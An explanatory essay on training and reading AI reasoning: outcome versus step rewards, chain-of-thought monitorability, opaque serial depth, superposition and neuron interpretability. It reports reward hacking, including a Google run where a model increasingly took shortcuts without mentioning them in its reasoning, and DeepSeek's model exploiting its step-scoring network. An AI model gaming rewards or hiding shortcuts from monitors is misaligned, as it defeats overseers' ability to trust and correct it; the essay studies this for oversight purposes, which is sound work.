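In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model called R1-Zero had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025). A program gave the model an outcome reward for a correct final answer and another reward for putting its reasoning in the right place. On a 2024 mathematics competition, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

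DeepSeek's researchers also tried step rewards and gave them up. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the network that scored its steps. Human judges could have replaced that network, but they would have cost far more than a program that compares two numbers.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. For R1, the model released in 2025, DeepSeek started training with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it to make the reasoning easier for users to read.

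### How many examples each kind of supervision needs

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, worked out part of what a learner loses when it sees only answers. In their setting, an unknown rule produces each symbol from the text before it, and after T steps the last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either all T symbols of each training example or only the last one. As long as the family of possible rules is simple enough in a standard technical sense (finite VC dimension), they proved that:

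- a learner that sees every step needs a number of examples that does not depend on T;
- a learner that sees only answers may need a number that stays constant, grows in proportion to T, or grows at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules.

Going from 10 steps to 1,000 could therefore require 100 times as many answer-only examples, or no extra ones. The advantage comes from seeing correct reasoning, as a student does in worked solutions. In the theorem's setting, nobody grades the learner's own steps, so the theorem fits training on demonstrations better than it fits the step scores of Lightman and colleagues.

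A complete demonstration also takes a lot of work, since someone has to supply all T steps. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that a learner can learn from far fewer. They study tasks that apply the same rule at every step to update a running state, such as the remainder of a long sum. Their method learns short stretches, joins them into longer ones, and needs to be given the correct state only at chosen points. The number of these labels grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

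A second setting has no step labels, only a checker for final states and a pretrained model that can already solve short stretches. Suppose a task has 20 stretches and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward for the final answer. It can still learn from final-answer rewards if it masters short tasks first and builds up to longer ones. This may help explain why final-answer rewards have worked better than their critics expected, although the theorem covers only deterministic rules that depend on the current state and input.

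### Google's accidental penalty

Rewarding outcomes mostly leaves the wording of a model's reasoning alone, but scoring the reasoning itself puts direct pressure on what it says. Google reported a case where this happened by mistake in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

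Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that open mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen talk of shortcuts fall by more than half and might have thought the penalty was working.

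In a similar Google run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The two runs come close to being a pair of systems that differ mainly in one training choice, which is evidence that historical cases lack. Neither run was planned as an experiment, and the penalised one was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be different elsewhere. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

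The result raises a concern about step supervision, because rewarding steps that look right may produce steps that only look right, making the text weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Judging steps for correctness differs from punishing a model for admitting something, and Uesato and colleagues did find fewer reasoning errors. But developers who use the same text to train a model and to oversee it should expect some conflict between the two uses.

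### How much a model can compute without writing

The chain of thought is useful for oversight only while models need it. Opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2026, captures how much a design can do without it: the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that does not pass through anything people can read. A simplified count for a network with 60 layers shows how much the design matters:

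| Design | Longest run of layers without readable text |
|---|---|
| Standard: each written token starts a new pass | 60 |
| Recurrent depth: 20 of the layers run four times in each pass | 120 |
| Hidden state carried from token to token, for 1,000 tokens | 60,000 |
| Diffusion: 48 revisions of a draft, if the states between them are unreadable | 2,880 |
| Diffusion: the same, if the states between them are readable | 60 |

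Sheffield and colleagues report that among models with public weights, the depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They expect it to keep growing slowly if developers only enlarge standard designs, and to jump if developers carry hidden states over from one token to the next. Developers can calculate the measure before training, so it can help them decide what to build. But it does not reflect most of the effects of training, and Google's accidental penalty, for example, would not have changed it.

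A diffusion model starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block many times. Between revisions, Google's DiffusionGemma passes on both the draft and a set of vectors that people cannot read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated upper limits on the model's depth, counting elementary operations instead of layers. The limit is 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, the corresponding standard model. For DiffusionGemma, it is 23,571 if the states between revisions count as readable, and 608,016 if they count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times the Gemma 4 limit. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually needs 12 to 16.

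To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues cut the vectors down to the few most probable tokens at each position. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not change when they kept only eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3 percent. Most of the tokens that passed the probability cutoff were guesses at the final text at or near that position. Monitors could also learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's. The lower figure therefore seems fairer for this model. Engels and colleagues caution that this result depends on how Google built and trained the model, and that heavy outcome-based training might make a future model's states harder to read.

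Recurrent depth became a subject of public dispute in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used it in its Astra model. The technique runs the same layers several times, which gets more out of a smaller, cheaper network but leaves more of the reasoning unwritten. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one pass, so if the figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes of this kind.

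Pachocki also said in September that monitoring might become harder even without such changes in design. Two months later, Pachocki (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes in design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect the reasoning of more capable models to be harder to monitor. If they are right, a developer who avoids recurrent designs would slow this decline but not stop it.

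### Training for readability

Developers may be able to make reasoning more informative by rewarding it for how much it reveals about the answer that follows, as Anwar and colleagues do. For each question, their method samples several pairs of reasoning and answer. It then compares an answer's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability across all the sampled reasoning. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), about 0.83 before an adjustment for length. If the answer is equally probable after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning gave no specific information about it. Another penalty limits how much training changes which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that the words keep their old meanings.

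In one experiment, researchers first trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which saves computing power but leaves out steps. Another language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training then recovered 56.3 percent of that loss while keeping 80.2 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss.

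The original loss was modest, and an automatic judge may overrate reasoning that merely reads well. Anwar and colleagues have some evidence against that worry. When they applied the same training to models whose reasoning they had not first degraded, unsafe behaviour became easier to predict from the reasoning, and the reasoning mattered more to the final answer. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, their reward never penalises a model for what its reasoning reveals. It also makes the reasoning more informative without anyone having to label the steps, and the work of labelling was one reason DeepSeek abandoned step rewards.

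## Distributed representations: many concepts stored across the same neurons

People can at least read a model's written reasoning, but the activity inside the model consists only of numbers. How easily people can interpret those numbers depends partly on how the network spreads concepts across its neurons.

In a local representation, one unit stands for one concept, so a network that represents apes would have a chimpanzee unit, a gorilla unit and so on. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) made the classic case for the distributed kind. Hinton and his colleagues granted that local representations are easier to understand, because the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge, but argued that distributed ones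 use the same units more efficiently.

### The case for distributed codes

Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local code, training changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. In a distributed code, chimpanzees and gorillas share many active units, so the same change also makes the network predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the link between onions and the units that all apes share, but the link to the units that distinguish chimpanzees remains.

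A local code also needs a spare unit with suitable connections for every new concept. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The chance that at least one of them is connected to a particular set of six others is one in a million. In a distributed code, training can add a concept by creating a new pattern over existing units.

Distributed codes also tolerate damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter strings to arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, and it gave the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words instead of deleting a single word, and the damaged network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests.

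The drawback is that nobody can point to the place where such a network stores a particular item. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged this, though they doubted that local codes were as transparent as they looked. They warned that if the work depends on many units influencing one another, even a person who wired up every unit by hand may only think they understand the result.

### A distributed network that people could read

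In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used backpropagation to train a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to output the right people. The input had a separate unit for each person, so it didn't show which people were similar. But information about the 24 people had to pass through a layer of six units, so training had to find a way to encode each person in that layer.

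Hinton could tell what several of the six units did from their incoming weights. One separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with a medium activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. No unit encoded a person's sex, probably because a relationship such as "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer.

The trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another run with different random starting weights. This was a very small test, but matching people to answers by simple correlation would have done badly on it. The network had therefore probably learned some of the families' structure.

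Hinton also deliberately made the network easier to read. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2 percent, so that only weights that helped reduce the error stayed large. He trained this version for 1,500 passes through the examples, although 573 passes without the shrinking had been enough to make the error negligible.

Distributed codes can be readable, at least when a task has a few strong regularities and the network has enough units to represent them. A language model has to store far more, including facts about people its training text mentions less than once per million tokens.

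### How many concepts fit

In a local code, each concept has its own unit, so n on/off units can represent n concepts. If each concept is instead a pattern across all the units, they can represent up to 2ⁿ concepts, or 1,024 with ten units. But most of that capacity is lost when the network has to represent several concepts at once.

Olah (2023), in an informal note also called *Distributed Representations*, explains the problem with examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. A network has to represent 16 objects, which come in four colours and four shapes:

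| Code | Units needed | What one unit stands for | A red circle and a blue square together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One object, such as a red circle | Clear |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape | Looks the same as a blue circle and a red square |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing in particular | May look like a single, different object |

In the dense code, every possible pattern represents an object. If a red circle turns on units 1 and 2 and a blue square turns on unit 3, the two together turn on units 1, 2 and 3, which is the pattern for some third object.

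People often call both compositional and dense codes "distributed", but Olah argues that they use opposite strategies. A compositional code gives each independent feature its own unit, or at least its own direction, and combines features to describe objects. People can then understand it piece by piece, and what the network learns about red circles can carry over to red squares. A dense code fits in more objects by superposition, which means storing more features than there are units. The strategies compete for the same patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they use up all 2ⁿ patterns, but when most combinations never occur, the network can use their patterns to store additional features.

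Hinton and colleagues had already calculated in 1986 how much this depends on rarity. In their example, each middle unit stands for a set of w words, and each word activates u units. A feature of meaning, such as "animal", turns on only if every active unit has at least one word with that feature in its set. The danger is that a wrong feature turns on because each active unit happens to have some other word with that feature. If a fraction p of all words have the feature, the probability of this is

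f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

Suppose each unit serves 40 words and each word activates 20 units, which lets 1,000 units store 2,000 words. The chance f of wrongly assigning a feature to a word that lacks it rises steeply as the feature becomes more common, from about 2 in 10 billion when 1 percent of words have the feature to 72 percent when 10 percent do.

### Three features in two neurons

Real neurons have graded activations, so a feature can correspond to a direction: a fixed proportion between the neurons' activations. Suppose two neurons have to record whether a text is in French, is about law and is about football. They can do so with three directions 120 degrees apart:

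| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The activations for a text are the sum of the rows for its features. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the feature's row, adds the results and applies a ReLU.

A French text about neither law nor football gives activations of 1 and 0. The reading for French is 1, and the readings for law and football are both −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network recovers all three features perfectly. A French legal text gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for French and law are both 0.5, half their true strength. In a French text about football law, the three features cancel out, so both activations and all three readings are zero. These errors are called interference, and they occur only when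 features appear together.

With two neurons, the three directions have to overlap heavily, but larger networks have much more room. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but two random directions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. If ten other features are active, their random interference adds up to about 0.1, which a network can filter out. If 1,000 are active, it adds up to about 1, as large as the feature's own signal. A network can therefore hold far more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at a time.

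### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements without anyone asking for them. They made artificial inputs in which they knew every feature. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer hidden values and then reconstruct the list:

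h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. WᵀW contains the overlaps between directions, and b is a list of biases, one for each feature. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 features into five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the other 15. As features became active less often, the network stored more of them, at first by putting less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When features were rarer still, it packed them more tightly and stopped reserving dimensions for the most important features.

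A smaller case shows why rarity matters. Two equally important features have to share one dimension, and each is active with probability p. The network can store one and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. With the biases at zero, the average losses are:

- p/3 if it drops one feature, because it is wrong whenever that feature is active;
- p²/3 if it stores both, because it is wrong only when both are active.

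If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, storing both instead of dropping one cuts the loss by a factor of 100. If both are always active, the two options have equal loss, and adding a bias that fills in the dropped feature's average value makes dropping it better. Without the ReLU, each feature would register as a negative amount of the other even when it was active alone, and storing more features than dimensions would never reduce the loss.

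Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 inputs. The network handled more when inputs were rarely nonzero, though only approximately. When inputs were often nonzero, each neuron handled just one.

Elhage and colleagues estimate how many features a set of neurons can store by using a result from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering signals from few measurements. The result implies that the maximum number of features grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but that the maximum per neuron rises steeply as features become rarer. It is about 33 times higher for features active one time in 1,000 than for features active one time in ten.

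The experiment proves that ordinary training can produce superposition, because the researchers knew the true features and could look for them directly. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The evidence about large models is indirect, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Real features also depend on one another, unlike most of those in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues think that superposition and a mixture of readable and unreadable neurons probably carry over to real networks. They are much less sure about the tidy geometric arrangements they found.

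### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that look unrelated. One possible explanation for this observation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must help represent several features. But a neuron can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Suppose two neurons store only two features, French and law. French activates both neurons at 0.71, while law activates the first at 0.71 and the second at −0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the features' directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, and a researcher can recover both features by rotating the axes. A neuron may also look polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. To someone who knew no physics,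 a neuron that tracked entropy would appear to respond sometimes to heat and sometimes to the mixing of gases.

If a network has more features than axes, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Researchers trying to make the network readable then have to look for more directions than there are axes, as they do with sparse autoencoders, and they can't easily tell when they have found them all. According to Elhage and colleagues, a complete list of directions would help people show that a model lacks some harmful mechanism, instead of just failing to find one.

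### Why one change affects several behaviours

The same two-neuron network shows what overlap does to control. Suppose an engineer wants the network to stop detecting French and removes a neuron:

| Text | Both neurons present | Neuron 1 removed | Neuron 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French 1 | Nothing | French 1 |
| Legal | Law 1 | Law 0.75 | Law 0.25, football 0.25 |
| Football | Football 1 | Football 0.75 | Law 0.25, football 0.25 |

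Removing neuron 1 eliminates French but also weakens the other two features by a quarter. Removing neuron 2 leaves French intact but makes law and football impossible to tell apart. Changing a single weight has side effects too. If the engineer tries to weaken law by setting its weight of 0.87 to zero, football texts start to register as partly about law.

In a large network, each neuron contributes to many more features, but less to each one. An engineer who knows the features' directions can do much less damage to other features by removing one feature's direction instead of a neuron. With an overlap of 0.03, removing the French feature this way would reduce the law feature by only about 0.001. Superposition therefore makes features hard to edit mainly by making their directions hard to find, although small overlaps can still add up when an edit changes many features.

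The property that helps a distributed network tolerate damage also makes it resist editing. In the word network of 1986, 83 of the 140 errors after the removal of a unit were exact meanings of other words, so the damaged network's wrong answers often looked normal. Hinton and colleagues also added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and then retrained the network without a few of the words. Those words also recovered substantially, although the pairings of words with meanings were random and unrelated to one another. Such recovery is useful after accidental damage, but it would be a problem for a developer who had damaged the network on purpose to make it forget something.

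Retraining a network on new material can also make it abruptly lose what it learned before. Psychologists had shown this failure, known as catastrophic forgetting, by 1990. A later algorithm reduced it considerably by making the codes for different items overlap less. This is fairly direct evidence that overlap caused much of the forgetting, at least in small networks.

Overlap may also help attackers. If many features interfere slightly with an important one, an attacker can combine small changes to all of them to disrupt it. Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed in their toy models, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. They hesitate to blame superposition for similar weaknesses in real networks, because those weaknesses have other plausible explanations.

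### Objections from the 1980s to the 2000s

The most famous critics of distributed codes, Fodor and Pylyshyn, objected that these codes lack structure. Their 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, considers how a network could represent the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The network might activate features for John as agent, Bill as agent, Mary as patient, Sally as patient, loving and hating. But the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would activate the same features. More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but the network would then need roughly as many features as a language has sentences. In a symbolic system, the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary", and its place in the sentence shows its role.

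Hinton and colleagues had already called the relation between a whole and its parts a major stumbling block for distributed theories, and had proposed special patterns that combine a thing with its role. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could handle structure by implementing a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* describes their challenge as a dilemma: a network that cannot explain the orderly structure of thought is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system offers no alternative to symbols.

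Language models routinely keep track of who did what to whom and write long computer-checked proofs, so the objection has not held up as a limit on what networks can do. It has held up better as a warning about interpreting them. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that researchers who look for individual meaningful directions may miss how a network connects features. Some directions may work like reference numbers, linking a person to an action without having any meaning of their own. A complete list of active features could then include John, Mary and loving without showing who loves whom.

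Defenders of local coding came mostly from psychology and neuroscience, and they mainly wanted to know how brains work. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* notes that people often saw distributed codes as characteristic of connectionism and local codes as characteristic of its classical rival. Mike Page, who argued for local models in 2000, rejected such a clean division. By his definition, restated in *Localist models in psychology*, a model is localist for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it. Such a model can also contain distributed codes. Hinton's family-tree network similarly had one unit per person at its input and output and distributed codes in between.

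In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers challenged the common claim that evidence from the brain favours distributed codes. He reviewed recordings of single neurons, some of which respond very selectively, and concluded that local models explain the recordings better. Critics replied that it is hard to specify what a supposedly local unit represents. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe suggested that the cortex may contain both highly distributed and highly local codes. He also pointed out that researchers find selective neurons suspiciously often. If each neuron responded to only one person or object out of many thousands, a test with a limited set of pictures should almost never include the right one. The same problem arises when researchers interpret an artificial neuron from a limited set of examples.

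The brain evidence does not settle how engineers should have built artificial networks. A 2014 result from the localist side is more relevant. Bowers and colleagues trained a network to hold several words in memory at once using the same units, and it developed units that each responded to a single letter or word. This fits the 2022 toy model, in which networks share neurons among features that rarely occur together and separate features that often do.

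### Whether anyone chose these codes

The toy model learned superposition without being designed to, because the loss rewarded storing more features and nothing rewarded keeping them separate. The decision to train every layer using the error in the final output therefore probably influenced today's networks more than the 1986 advocates of distributed codes did. Even if those advocates had preferred local codes, backpropagation would probably have produced distributed ones in any network with too few neurons for its task.

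Researchers could still have trained networks to keep concepts in separate neurons. Assigning a concept to each hidden unit by hand was practical only for small tasks, because someone had to know all the concepts in advance. Changing the training objective was easier, and Hinton did a little of this when he shrank the weights of his family-tree network. Elhage and colleagues eliminated superposition in their toy models by penalizing hidden activity, but this raised the loss. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report that different starting weights and training methods produced toy models with one feature per neuron, in some conditions apparently without raising the loss.

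Olah's distinction also suggests that the 1986 case for distributed representations combined two benefits that networks can have separately. Composition, which people can read, lets a network generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas, while superposition adds capacity but makes the code hard to read. A network with enough neurons could in principle generalise this way without superposition. Elhage and colleagues expect that removing superposition would greatly reduce performance if the number of neurons is fixed, because language contains so many rare features. They think the loss could be much smaller in designs where inactive neurons use almost no computing power.

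## How readable individual neurons turn out to be

The toy model of superposition showed that training can pack unrelated features into the same neurons, but its features were artificial. If most neurons in a real language model also mix unrelated concepts, then distributed representations are a large part of why people cannot read the model. After 2020, much of the field came to believe that most neurons do mix unrelated concepts, but in 2026 several groups published measurements that suggest otherwise.

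### The evidence against neurons

The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014 and that interpretability researchers used as a standard test case. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata describes a circuit (a group of connected neurons that do a job together) that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. It seemed to show superposition directly. A car detector appeared to feed a set of dog detectors. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons would read the combination back out.

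Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the older GPT-2, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. By the project's loosest measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. That same year Anthropic had a person rate neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

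### Sparse autoencoders and their troubles

If neurons mix features, researchers have to look for the features' directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from a model's activity. It takes a list of activations x, expands it into a longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + b)

x̂ = W₂f + c

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

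The autoencoder learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b and c during training. The loss L is lower when the copy x̂ is more accurate and when fewer features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. For the pair of neurons that stored French, law and football, a good sparse autoencoder would learn three features, and a French text would activate only the French one. People label each feature from the texts that activate it. In Anthropic's 2023 study, features found this way had a median score of 12 out of 14. Sparse autoencoders then became the field's main tool.

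A sparse autoencoder's copy of a model's activations is never perfect, and what it misses can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first undoes far more training.

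*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further drawbacks. A feature can split into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also absorb cases that belong to a general one, so a feature for animals might not activate when the text mentions a cat.

A readable feature may not reflect anything the model has learned. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track human emotions, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the apparent meaning must come from the data or the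 method. High readability scores, including those that researchers now report for neurons, therefore need to be compared with scores from random networks.

### A fairer comparison with neurons

Nearly all language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks contain the neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

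Earlier comparisons between sparse autoencoders and "neurons" often used the output of a whole MLP block, where the neurons' vectors are added together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of individual neurons. They suspect this works better because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons.

Their main test was grammatical agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. Suppose the full model scores "are" 6 points above "is", and the gap shrinks to 1 point when every neuron is at its average. Two numbers then describe a circuit:

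- If the circuit alone gives a gap of 5.5 points, its faithfulness is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.9.
- If the gap is 1.5 points when only the circuit's neurons are at their averages, its completeness score is (1.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.1.

A perfect circuit scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. Using individual neurons' activations instead of the blocks' outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between these circuits and those built from sparse autoencoders. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to a perfect score.

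Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with two possible answers, so a small circuit is less surprising there than it would be for a task like writing a legal brief. But Arora and colleagues also traced a task with an intermediate step, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons encoded the step from city to state, and changing them changed the model's answer.

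### What went wrong in InceptionV1

Cammarata later joined Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, and in October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread the early evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports his explanation that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and cars. As for the car stored among dog neurons, Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. The combination is therefore useless as storage. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

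He attributes the unreadable last layer to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and says weak interpretability tools made the result look more incoherent than it was. InceptionV1 predates the best-known changes designers made to help deep layers learn: batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range during training, and shortcut connections, which let gradients skip layers.

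Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He judges 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the new last layer to be easily interpretable. This is close to the controlled comparison that the historical record lacks. Both networks learned end to end from image labels, and neither was trained to keep concepts in separate neurons. So at least in this case, neither end-to-end training on labels nor the freedom to spread concepts across neurons was enough to make neurons unreadable. However, the improvements were made together, so their effects can't be separated, and "easily interpretable" is his own judgment.

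He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things. Instead, the small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against superposition in image networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they have to store a vast number of rare facts and the toy model packed features most tightly when they were rare.

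### Counting a neuron's jobs

A neuron in a current language model can usually have a large positive or a large negative activation. In a common design it calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth relative of ReLU:

activation = g/(1 + e^(−g)) · u

With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. Changing u to −2 makes it about −5.7, so the neuron adds its vector in the opposite direction. With g = −3 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides separately and calls them poles.

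In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one thing.

Some neurons appeared to have extra functions only because of limits in the tools used to interpret them. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responded to seemingly unrelated text, often because it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

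Other cases come from how neurons change during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later came to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and finds it much less worrying than arbitrary packing because each step makes sense. But someone who knows only the first and last triggers would still call them unrelated. To predict when the neuron will fire, a person needs the whole list of triggers or has to watch the neuron develop. Part of the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent therefore reflects a broader definition of what counts as one job. The figures also come from different models and tests.

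### Three tests at Goodfire

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is a co-author. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

In one experiment, switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on every pass raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. If loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of training compute, as early scaling studies of language models found, training with a little over half the compute would raise the loss by about the same amount. The damage is noticeable, but much smaller than Bushnaq's estimate for inserting a single sparse autoencoder into 2024 models.

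In another analysis, Tigges and colleagues identified each neuron's roles in its circuits by grouping the occasions on which it fires according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, mostly represents Colorado but has a rare role involving tornadoes. Some neurons remained genuinely polysemantic.

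Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model then used each description in three ways:

- It told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- It guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the guesses in place of the missing neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote new texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

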